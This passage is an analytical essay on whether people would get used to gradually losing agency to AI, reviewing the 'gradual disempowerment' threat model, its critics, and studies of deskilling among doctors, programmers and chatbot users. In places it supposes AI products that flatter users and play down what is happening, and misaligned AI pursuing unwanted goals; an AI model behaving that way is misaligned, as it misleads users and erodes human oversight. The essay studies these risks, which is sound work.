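A restored place lets people experience a better state of nature directly. Gilchrist and colleagues recommend reintroducing lost species to Britain's national parks, where many people would see them. During a five-year trial that returned beavers to the River Otter in south-west England, residents said they enjoyed their walks more and felt excited and privileged. These responses show that people liked having the beavers, but not that they came to expect more of other rivers, which raising a baseline would require.

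The same authors describe resistance to bringing back wild boar and lynx, and to more trees in the Lake District. A person who regards bare hills as natural may see a new wood as damage. Visiting the wood could change that person's mind, but people who dislike the idea are less likely to go. Gilchrist and colleagues sensibly recommend monitoring the social effects of reintroductions as well as the ecological ones.

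Information campaigns are cheaper and can reach people who never visit. Liu and colleagues' lake graphs made climate change seem more serious, but the researchers measured this right after people saw the graphs. A campaign would have to affect people for years. If people forget a historical figure as easily as they seem to forget the weather of a decade ago, a single announcement will do little. An agency could instead publish the oldest reliable figure beside the new one every year, so people don't have to remember it.

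None of these measures would be enough for someone with an adaptive preference. A Maine lobster fisher who has given up on cod already knows they used to be plentiful. He would need a reason to believe that the cod could return and that he would be allowed to catch some.

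## The argument that losing human agency to AI would come to seem normal

Some researchers think people could lose control of their societies to AI even if AI never seizes power. They call this hypothesis gradual disempowerment. Companies, governments and individuals would replace human work and judgement with AI one task at a time, usually for a sensible reason, until people had little influence left. If people got used to each replacement as it happened, they might never object to the overall loss of influence.

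In this argument, human agency means people's effective ability to make, understand and reverse the decisions that shape their lives and institutions. People could lose one part of it and keep another. A town council that votes on a budget drafted by AI still makes the decision, but if no councillor can follow the calculations, the council no longer understands it.

Writers on AI already borrow from the literature on slow decline. Jedlička (2026) notes in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who studies AI risk, uses the boiling frog as a metaphor for AI harms that build up until society collapses.

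### What Kulveit and colleagues claim

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out the best-known version of the hypothesis in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They begin by claiming that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to work, pay taxes and pass on ideas. They think people underrate how much being needed protects them, because nobody has ever seen a society that could do without people.

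When AI does a job better or more cheaply than people, they lose the wages as well as the work. People who earn less have less influence over what companies produce, and managers may leave decisions to AI because it is faster. AI could also produce most of what people read and watch, and become a common companion. Until now ideas have spread only through human minds, so ideas that ruined their believers tended to die out. AI can spread ideas without relying on human minds, which removes that limit.

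A state that is funded by taxes on AI profits, and uses AI for administration and security, has less reason to please its citizens. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed", and that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because they needed them.

A loss in one of these areas can speed up losses in the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers.

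Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people have a shrinking share of influence but may be richer than they are today. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even what they need to live.

### Whether the argument needs people to be unaware

80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, concedes in *Gradual disempowerment* that it may be hard to imagine people letting themselves lose agency to AI systems that aren't actively deceiving them. Kulveit and colleagues answer mainly by pointing to incentives.

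Suppose an accountancy firm charges £1,000 for an audit by people, and a rival charges £600 for an equally good one by AI. The firm's partners may understand that switching to AI will reduce human influence, but they still have to switch or lose clients. Their government could ban AI audits, but the country might then lose business to others that allow them. Even if everyone involved knew how far human influence had declined, their incentives would be the same.

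Perception plays a smaller part in the argument than competition does. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that economic growth could mask the loss of influence, and that once culture has changed, people may have no outside reference point from which to judge it. That second worry is close to shifting baseline syndrome. But on this argument, even if people kept a reference point, competition would still force accountants to switch to AI.

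In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit (2025) describes a different failure of perception, this one among experts. Experts who hear that AI will weaken workers often reply that the state will redistribute income. If they are then told that the state may stop needing its citizens, they rely on culture or democratic institutions, which the same change could weaken. Others change the subject to a more familiar AI risk. Kulveit suspects that careers and research funding make this problem hard for them to think about.

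Kulveit's claim is one person's impression of many conversations. It is difficult to test because an expert with a good reason to reject the argument might look much like one who is avoiding it. If Kulveit is right, experts are overlooking the problem because of their incentives, and the speed of the loss would have little effect on whether they notice it.

### Five premises

The claim that people would get used to the loss needs its own argument. It has five premises:

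1. Human agency falls in small steps.
2. Nobody measures each step, or ordinary variation hides it.
3. People's sense of normal follows recent experience, or newcomers reset it.
4. Nobody consults a trusted record of the earlier state.
5. By the time anyone compares the present with the past, going back is costly.

If all five premises are true, people could end up in a situation they would have rejected had they seen it beside the starting point. Someone who thought each premise was 80% likely and independent of the others would put the chance that all five are true at 33% (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). But the premises are related. For instance, if nobody measures human agency, there will be less of a record to consult.

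### Small steps that nobody measures

Imagine a benefits office where each caseworker decides 40 applications a day, spending 12 minutes on each. The office buys an AI system that summarises the files. A year later the system also starts recommending decisions, and caseworkers gradually learn to trust it. Eventually each of them approves 400 recommendations a day, spending just over a minute on each. According to the office's records, a human has approved every decision throughout.

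The office might also record how often caseworkers overrule the system. If the rate falls from 10% to 1%, the system may have improved, or the caseworkers may have stopped checking. The office could find out which by adding applications with known errors, but it would have to suspect a problem before it tried this.

Formal authority can long outlast real authority. Kulveit gave an example in the discussion of Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. The monarch once had a large say in these taxes and could spend the money, but now has practically no power over either, although "His Majesty" is still on the letterhead.

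Another participant objected that kings did not lose power seamlessly. The English executed Charles I and overthrew James II, and the French executed Louis XVI. Both points seem right. The royal title hid how much had changed, but people at the time could not have mistaken the execution of a king for ordinary variation.

Losing agency to AI could also involve obvious shocks. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) describes gradual loss of control as the result of many small disruptions that interact in non-linear ways. In tightly connected systems, minor failures can combine into a sudden large one, such as a week-long bank outage, which everyone affected would notice. How abrupt a change seems also depends on whom it affects. A company that replaces 500 people at once barely changes the national employment figures, but the change is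 abrupt for those 500 people.

A deeper problem is that human agency has no agreed unit. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Chin, Chiodo and colleagues find that even people who write at length about losing control often don't define it. The paper defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and points out that it depends on whose control is at issue and at what level. In the benefits office, the manager may gain control over how many cases the office clears, while applicants lose any chance of having a decision explained. Nobody can add that gain and loss together the way a fisheries scientist adds up tonnes of cod.

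Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking human influence through several indicators, including AI's share of the economy. These could reveal part of the change, although an indicator can lag behind what it measures. Human agency itself has no unit. If nobody can measure it, people may miss its decline, but researchers will also find it hard to show that it is declining.

### Who remembers life before AI

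In Pauly's account, the steady loss of fish became hard to see because one generation of scientists replaced another. AI is changing much faster than that. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, notes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the disempowerment is gradual only by comparison with a sudden takeover. Anyone now in their thirties went through school without AI chatbots and will probably remember that time for another half-century. Davidson similarly argues that radical cultural change often happens because the older generation dies off, and that there won't be time for that here.

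Some groups, however, turn over quickly. The table shows what share of a group's members would have joined before a change, assuming that everyone stays for the same length of time and that people join and leave at an even rate.

| Group | Years each person spends in it | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Staff in a job that people keep for eight years | 8 | 38% | 0% | 0% |
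| A profession with 40-year careers | 40 | 88% | 75% | 50% |
| Adults who live 60 years after turning 18 | 60 | 92% | 83% | 67% |

Within four years, a university could lose every student who had written an essay there without AI, while most of its professors still remembered such essays. In EDUCAUSE Review's *GenAI and Creeping Cognitive Displacement Syndrome* (2026), a teacher describes watching many students come to depend on AI over three years, so gradually that they did not notice. This is one teacher's impression, but it shows how a teacher who stays can see a change that is hard for the students themselves to see.

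In a whole country, newcomers would take decades to change the majority's view, so a quick loss of agency would be complete long before they did. Suppose that 80% of adults who remember an earlier arrangement would vote to restore it, but only 30% of newcomers would. A majority would support restoring it until newcomers made up 60% of voters, which would take 36 years on the assumptions in the table's last row.

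Personal baselines could change sooner. Moore and colleagues found that people stopped tweeting about unusually cold weeks after about five years of them. If support among those who remember the earlier arrangement similarly fell from 80% to 50%, the majority would disappear as soon as the first newcomers voted. But a person can stop tweeting about the cold and still want it to end, so the weather data cannot show that support would fall this far.

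People whose sense of normal is a few years out of date will also keep noticing a fast change until it slows. Normalization therefore better explains why people might not reverse a quick loss of agency than why they would allow it in the first place.

In one respect, AI may be easier to get used to than bad weather. Someone who types a single sentence and gets back a finished research report may feel more powerful than before, and no discomfort draws their attention to their smaller share of the work.

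### Plentiful records and who reads them

People in 2040 will have an enormous archive of how society worked before AI, including old laws, court judgments, meeting minutes and job descriptions. They could even recreate some of the earlier conditions by giving students an exam paper from 2015 and taking away their computers. Ecologists seldom have such a good remedy for shifting baselines, since nobody can go back and count the sawfish of the eighteenth-century Persian Gulf.

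Records of past conditions are only useful if people have a reason to consult them. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example from American schools. Thomas Kane, an education researcher at Harvard, says that students' progress began to decline after policymakers switched off "the early warning system of test-based accountability". A new federal law kept annual tests but weakened the pressure on schools to respond to them, so officials still had the results but could more easily ignore them. The timing alone doesn't prove that the law caused the decline.

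The same essay questions the baseline that Kulveit and colleagues use. They describe today's institutions as fairly well aligned with what people want, but the essay cites Gilens and Page's study of 1,779 policy issues in the United States between 1981 and 2002, which found that the majority of citizens generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. Treating the level of human agency just before AI as natural may repeat the mistake of measuring North Sea fish against a 1970 baseline. Kulveit and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't regard existing institutions as just or wholly satisfactory, only as aligned to a degree that AI could reduce. A late baseline can show that kind of loss, but not how much influence people had already lost.

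The record is also useful only if people trust it. Davidson imagines a future in which most people prefer AI products that flatter them and play down what is happening. A minority would still use truthful ones, but others would take their warnings as a personal attack. A huge archive would do little good if most people explored it through AI that told them what they wanted to hear. Davidson considers this scenario coherent but unlikely, because AI has to be truthful about anything people can check, and that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects.

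### The cost of going back

Reversal could be expensive whether or not people in the benefits office remember the old system. The office's 20 caseworkers each approve 400 cases a day, for a total of 8,000. To give each case 12 minutes of human attention again, the office would need 200 caseworkers, and many of the people who knew how to do the job would have retired.

Jedlička describes this problem as lock-in: sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate with others make an early choice hard to undo. Before the Civil War, American railways used more than twenty incompatible track gauges. Every mile of track a company laid made it more expensive to change gauge, whatever its engineers thought normal. Lock-in is probably the best supported of the five premises, but it would be just as strong if people never got used to the change. Normalization makes the choice harder to undo only if it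 delays the comparison until more of the old skills have gone.

Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in different countries, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different laws and institutions. That would weaken the argument from normalization, since people who had forgotten their own past could still compare their country with one that had kept human caseworkers. Houston's children had no comparison of this kind. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push all countries in the same direction, which would eventually leave no such country to compare with.

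### A public that resists

Jedlička mainly objects that gradual scenarios treat the public as onlookers. Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, describe many ways one loss leads to another, but Jedlička thinks they leave out how people push back. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830–1834. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI, and protesters have gone on hunger strike against the development of advanced AI.

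According to reactance theory in psychology, people resist because a threat to a freedom they value motivates them to restore it. Jedlička expects that some people would come to depend on AI companies for their income and defend those companies, while others who had lost work or autonomy would organise against them.

Jedlička thinks that society could go through an upheaval because people expect extremely powerful AI, whether or not it has arrived, and calls this a "social singularity". If enough people believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does. A prediction about AI can have the opposite effect, by alarming people so much that they prevent what it describes.

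The Luddites are good evidence that people notice when a machine threatens their living, but weaker evidence about what happens afterwards. The immediate effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, as Jedlička accepts, and few people today find a mechanical loom strange. Reactance also depends on a person's baseline. An applicant who remembers talking to a caseworker may resent losing the chance, but someone who has only received automated decisions may not know that applicants ever had it.

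Jedlička concedes that disempowerment could proceed gradually for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted it. Revolutions often surprise even the people who take part in them, so a long period of calm would be weak evidence that people had accepted their situation.

Davidson has a different objection, that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI to help them. Davidson also doubts that everyone would lose power. If AI takes over all paid work, the income goes to the people who own the AI, and they could ask truthful AI systems where their decisions were leading. Davidson therefore thinks the convincing versions of the story either involve misaligned AI, which pursues goals that people don't want, or end with a small group holding most of the power. In the second case, the public might get used to having no influence, but the people in charge would know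 who had it.

Kulveit replied that owners depend on the state to enforce their property rights, and that the person nominally in charge of a large institution often serves it more than directs it. If a government built an AI system to serve the institution, the institution's leaders could have little to do except give formal approval.

### Whether the loss would be bad

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues that a peaceful loss of relative power need not be bad. European aristocrats lost much of their influence after the Industrial Revolution, but many still lived well, and most other people became better off. Barnett thinks humans could likewise keep their property and legal rights, and live on their investments as retirees do now. AI systems might also have interests that deserve moral weight, and if they do, a fair judgement would have to consider those interests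 too.

Humans could become much richer even as their share of all wealth fell. Suppose they own 90% of all wealth and their holdings grow by 3% a year, while AI systems own the other 10% and theirs grow by 5%. After about 114 years, the human share would have fallen to half, but humans would be 29 times as rich as when they started.

If that happened, people who came to accept their smaller share would not necessarily be making a mistake. They might have weighed the influence they lost against the wealth they gained and preferred the wealth. Davidson goes further and suggests that refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could be a grave error, because human decision-makers are often selfish and incompetent.

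Critics of Barnett's view doubt that the law would protect people from AI systems far more capable than themselves, just as chimpanzees could not have passed a law to keep humans out of their forests. Retirees today can also vote against a government that threatens their pensions. If people kept their wealth but lost the ability to reverse decisions, they would depend on the people or AI systems that made the rules. Barnett's argument works better for a loss of relative wealth than for a loss of human agency.

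### When people see the loss and cannot stop it

Even people who never got used to losing their influence might be unable to keep it. In the comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a co-author of the original paper said that giving everyone a fully aligned AI representative would not necessarily solve the important collective action problems. Each representative could explain the danger accurately and still advise its owner to keep using AI as long as everyone else did. In trying to make the best case for gradual disempowerment, Davidson also describes a world where some people see what is happening but others deny it, and rival countries cannot check whether the other side is keeping its promises.

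Whether normalization matters depends on whether people could have stopped the loss together.

| | People could stop the loss together | People could not stop it |
|---|---|---|
| They still object to it | They probably stop it | Incentives explain the loss |
| They have got used to it | Normalization explains the loss | It happens anyway, with less protest |

Kulveit and colleagues are mostly worried about the right-hand column, where normalization explains little. Normalization could still move people from one column to the other, because cooperation needs enough people who care. For example, a treaty or a strike might succeed with 60% support but fail with 40%, which is what remains if a third of its supporters stop caring.

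Surveys that ask only whether people are content with AI can't distinguish someone who has got used to it from someone who feels trapped. Researchers could instead ask whether people would want an earlier arrangement back if everyone else had to return to it too. An accountant who says yes still objects to the change and is going along with it because of competition. One who says no may have lowered her standards, or may have decided the new way is better.

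## Evidence on whether people notice what they hand over to AI

If people get used to losing agency to AI, those who hand work over to it would lose some skill or discretion and then come to see what is left as normal. To test this, researchers would have to do what studies of fish and birds have done, which is to measure the loss and also ask people with different lengths of exposure, in this case to AI, how things used to be.

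Suppose a hospital tests its staff every year on planning treatments without AI, and the average score falls from 80 to 60 in five years. The hospital then asks everyone what the average was five years ago. If long-serving staff say 80 and recent recruits say 60, the recruits have generational amnesia. If the long-serving staff also say 60, they have forgotten the earlier level or never noticed the fall. The hospital should also ask what score a competent planner ought to reach, because someone may know about the fall but think it doesn't matter now that AI does the planning.

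None of the main studies of AI users has done all of this. Some researchers measured people's skill but didn't ask them about it, and others asked but didn't measure the skill properly.

### Colonoscopies with and without AI

Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they work, and a Polish study published in 2025 suggests that doctors who get used to this help find adenomas less often without it. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that, across 1,443 unassisted colonoscopies, the study's 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of those done before AI was introduced and 22.4% of those done afterwards.

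The Polish researchers compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never used AI, so some other change, such as a different mix of patients, may explain the result. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further testing.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of 5 mm or more.

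| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100–1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither they nor the experienced doctors did significantly worse afterwards than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The fall in the Polish study corresponds to a ratio of about 0.73, just outside that interval. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different growths, but the experienced Norwegian doctors probably did not have a lasting loss as large as the Polish one, though they could have had a smaller one.

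Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when the researchers measured their unassisted work, but the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after doctors stop using AI. The loss would still matter if a hospital's AI failed for a day, because the doctors would have no time to recover. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

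Neither study reports what the doctors thought about their own performance, but a decline would have been hard for them to notice. A doctor who misses an adenoma usually gets no sign of it at the time. In 100 unassisted colonoscopies, a doctor would expect to find adenomas in about 28 patients at the earlier Polish rate and 22 at the later one. But a doctor whose skill had not changed would also see a drop of six or more from one group of 100 patients to the next about one time in five. To have an 80% chance of detecting the Polish fall at the usual threshold of two standard errors, a clinic would need about 820 colonoscopies from each period.

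### A year with AI in cancer treatment

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of a North American hospital system that had introduced AI to draft radiation treatments for cancer. The 42 participants included doctors, physicists, administrators and dosimetrists, who design the radiation plans. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and sat in on 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked.

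Planning became 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But one dosimetrist, who used to draw up three or four candidate plans by hand, now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's plan. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. A senior doctor told the researchers, "My intuition is rusting."

The evidence of lost skill comes mostly from the staff's own reports. The researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without AI, and it took them longer than it used to, but this was an informal exercise during a workshop.

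The study's evidence on noticing is mixed. Within months, some staff felt that something was wrong, while every official measure was still improving and an administrator was asking, "If everything looks good, what exactly is the problem?" A few took precautions. One made at least one plan a week without AI, and another ran a weekly bet in which colleagues could win a free coffee by predicting the AI's plan. But most people grew complacent, according to Ehsan and colleagues. In one workshop, participants described near misses that they had never connected with fading skill. Staff at a hospital without such workshops might not have made the connection.

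The researchers were particularly concerned about newer dosimetrists who had not yet mastered manual planning. These dosimetrists can't notice the loss of a skill they never had, and they may see working with AI as normal. That would be generational amnesia, but showing it would take a study much longer than a year.

### Short experiments on learning

Experiments give firmer evidence of cause because the researchers decide who gets the AI. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people 15 fraction problems. One group could ask an AI assistant for help with the first 12, then lost access without warning. On the last three problems, this group answered correctly 57% of the time, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. The AI group also skipped 20% of these problems, compared with 11% for the others.

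The first experiment probably exaggerated the difference. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who couldn't do fractions could pass this check by copying the AI's answers. In a second experiment, the researchers screened everyone before the AI was available. Among the 585 people who remained, the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

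How people used the AI seemed to matter. The 61% who said they mainly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people who had no AI. But participants chose how to use it, so less motivated people may have both asked for answers and given up sooner.

People don't forget how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour, so it is more likely that the people without AI got more practice, or that the people with AI, whose pay did not depend on being right, had got used to instant answers and did not feel like working for them.

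Longer studies have found a similar pattern. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which high-school students practised mathematics with unrestricted AI. They did better than other students during practice but worse once they had to work alone. A version of the AI designed to support learning largely prevented this harm. According to the same paper, experiments like these do not establish durable skill loss. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reports that an OECD review also found that people often perform better with AI but no better, and sometimes worse, after they lose it.

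Assisted work can also mislead whoever is judging it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026), participants solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask AI for help. They asked more often when the researchers made each request cheaper. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, and predictions based on their assisted scores were too high. A school or employer that sees only assisted work could therefore miss a loss of skill, even with excellent records.

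### Programmers who thought they were faster

People can also misjudge how AI affects their own work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this with 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. For each of 246 real tasks, the researchers chose at random whether the programmer could use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

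The sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, and the early-2025 tools are now well out of date. Even with these limits, the programmers' estimate was inaccurate, although they had just done the work themselves. But the trial measured speed, not skill or control, and someone who overrates how much AI helps can still know exactly how much they depend on it.

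METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took the original programmers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but neither result is clearly different from zero. It believes the real benefit is larger, because the programmers who expected most from AI often refused to take part, and an increasing share of programmers did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off.

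One programmer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The programmer's normal way of working had changed, but without amnesia, since the comparison depends on remembering what work was like before. The refusals to work without AI create a different problem, because researchers could lose the group that shows what unaided work is like.

A survey also suggests that technical workers remember the recent past. METR (2026) asked 349 of them how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median answer was 2 times for March 2026 and 1.3 times for March 2025. The 2025 figure is consistent with answers to earlier surveys, so respondents do not seem to have adjusted their memories to match the present. But they may have exaggerated both figures. METR could check two of the seven highest estimates against published work, and judged both too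 high. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) came closer to tracking confidence and accuracy over time. They surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times in six months, while the share using AI every day rose from 52% to 96%. On the hardest of four mathematical problems, 48% of answers were correct, but the share of people who thought they had answered correctly was about 35 percentage points higher.

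This pilot study had only 21 to 36 people in each round, and some joined or left between rounds. Because participants could use ChatGPT on the problems, their overconfidence may have been misplaced trust in the AI, and we can't tell from the scores whether anyone's own ability had declined.

### Conversations that people rate highly

Discretion is harder to measure than speed. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for conversations that might lead a person to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

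Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some people asked the chatbot who was right in a quarrel with their partner, or had it write every message in a romance and apparently sent them unchanged.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. They also rated conversations above average when there were signs that they had actually adopted a false belief. They rated conversations well below average when they had acted against their own values, often because they regretted what they had done. Some wrote that a message they had sent "wasn't me".

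This difference makes sense because people usually give up a belief once they recognise it is false. A message that causes a row gives its sender a reason to reconsider. People may therefore notice that they have handed over a decision mainly when it turns out badly.

A thumbs-up does not show that someone failed to notice they were delegating. Most of these people had asked directly for a verdict or a script, and they may have been happy to get one. Sharma and colleagues also saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not tell whether a satisfied user had regrets a month later.

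The researchers also examined over 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 and found that the share with a moderate or severe risk had grown. They could not say why. People may have come to trust the chatbot more, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

Sharma and colleagues do not count every lost skill as disempowerment. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation can still get where they want to go. On this view, a dosimetrist who forgets how to plan treatments by hand has lost agency only if she can no longer judge the AI's plan or insist on a different one.

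### Worrying about AI and using it anyway

Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots every day. The team, which included researchers from Google, interviewed them and watched them at home and at work in spring 2025. Most participants felt AI gave them more power over their lives. One business owner relied on a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors, but it failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot.

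Many of them also worried about becoming dependent. A man working out a simple sum had to stop himself from asking a chatbot and told himself, "You're getting dumb." Most were very sceptical about AI's effects on society, and one, a German actor, said, "I can't stop it." Yet they did not plan to change how they used AI.

This counts against the idea that people get used to AI without noticing. The participants could describe what they might be losing, as could some of the cancer specialists. The teacher who wrote in EDUCAUSE Review about students' growing dependence also described some students who knew they were dependent and felt unable to stop. They found writing without AI exhausting, and one felt "stupid" trying to do it. If the teacher's account is right, such students are more like smokers who know the risks than people who have forgotten what they lost.

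Worrying about AI, however, is different from knowing how much one relies on it. A man may tell a pollster that AI threatens human judgement without realising that he checks half as many of its answers as he did last year. A dosimetrist may know how many plans she has stopped drawing by hand but have no opinion about AI in general. Even if public concern rose in polls every year, that would not show that people had noticed their own losses. Polls are better evidence about whether the public would support limits on AI.

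Beacock and colleagues did not test anyone's skills, so participants' hopes and fears about themselves could both be wrong. They also recruited people who had already made AI part of their daily lives, so anyone who had noticed a loss and given up chatbots would not have been in the study.

### Records that would fix a baseline now

Later researchers will need records of what people could do and decide in the mid-2020s. Some exist, but only in a few places.

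| Record | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of unaided skill | Norway's national colonoscopy registry, which Pedersen and colleagues used to compare doctors before, during and after AI | Repeated tests without AI in most other kinds of work |
| Logs of who decides | A log of who decided what, when and why, which Ehsan and colleagues added to the radiation planning system | Logs that continue for years and cover many institutions |
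| Repeated surveys | METR's survey, which it wants to repeat with the same people, and three small rounds by Hümmer and colleagues | Large surveys that follow the same people for years with unchanged wording |
| Classified conversations | The instructions that Sharma and colleagues used to classify conversations, which they have published | Long-term samples from several AI companies |

Tests of unaided skill are the most urgent, because people who learned their work before AI will retire, and others may refuse to work without it. But testing doctors without AI can harm patients. The less experienced Norwegian doctors had a polyp detection rate 7.6 percentage points lower before they had AI than while they had it. If the AI caused that difference, these doctors would find polyps in about 76 fewer patients for every 1,000 colonoscopies they did without it. Hospitals could avoid some of this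 harm by testing doctors on recorded procedures.

A log that records only who approved each decision will be as uninformative as the benefits office's records. Including the approver's reason makes the log more useful, provided that AI did not write the reason. Staff may fear that managers will use the log to monitor them. At the hospital that Ehsan and colleagues studied, only clinicians could see the entries, and they could hide their names.

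Limited data retention also makes trends harder to study. Sharma and colleagues had to use rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones only for a limited time. Keeping conversations longer would threaten users' privacy, but a company could classify a sample each month and keep only the totals. It would also need to keep some test conversations and reclassify them whenever it changed the classifier. Otherwise, a shift in the totals caused by the new classifier could be mistaken for a change in behaviour.

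Surveys should ask about specific acts, such as how many AI recommendations a person rejected in the past week, because what people mean by vaguer terms like "being in control" can change. They should also ask what people think was usual five years earlier and what they would accept now.

Norway could combine a test and a survey fairly cheaply. Before showing doctors their figures from the registry, it could ask them to estimate how often they find polyps without AI, how often they did so five years ago and how often a competent doctor should. It could then check their memories against the registry and see whether doctors who trained before AI arrived have different standards from those who trained after.
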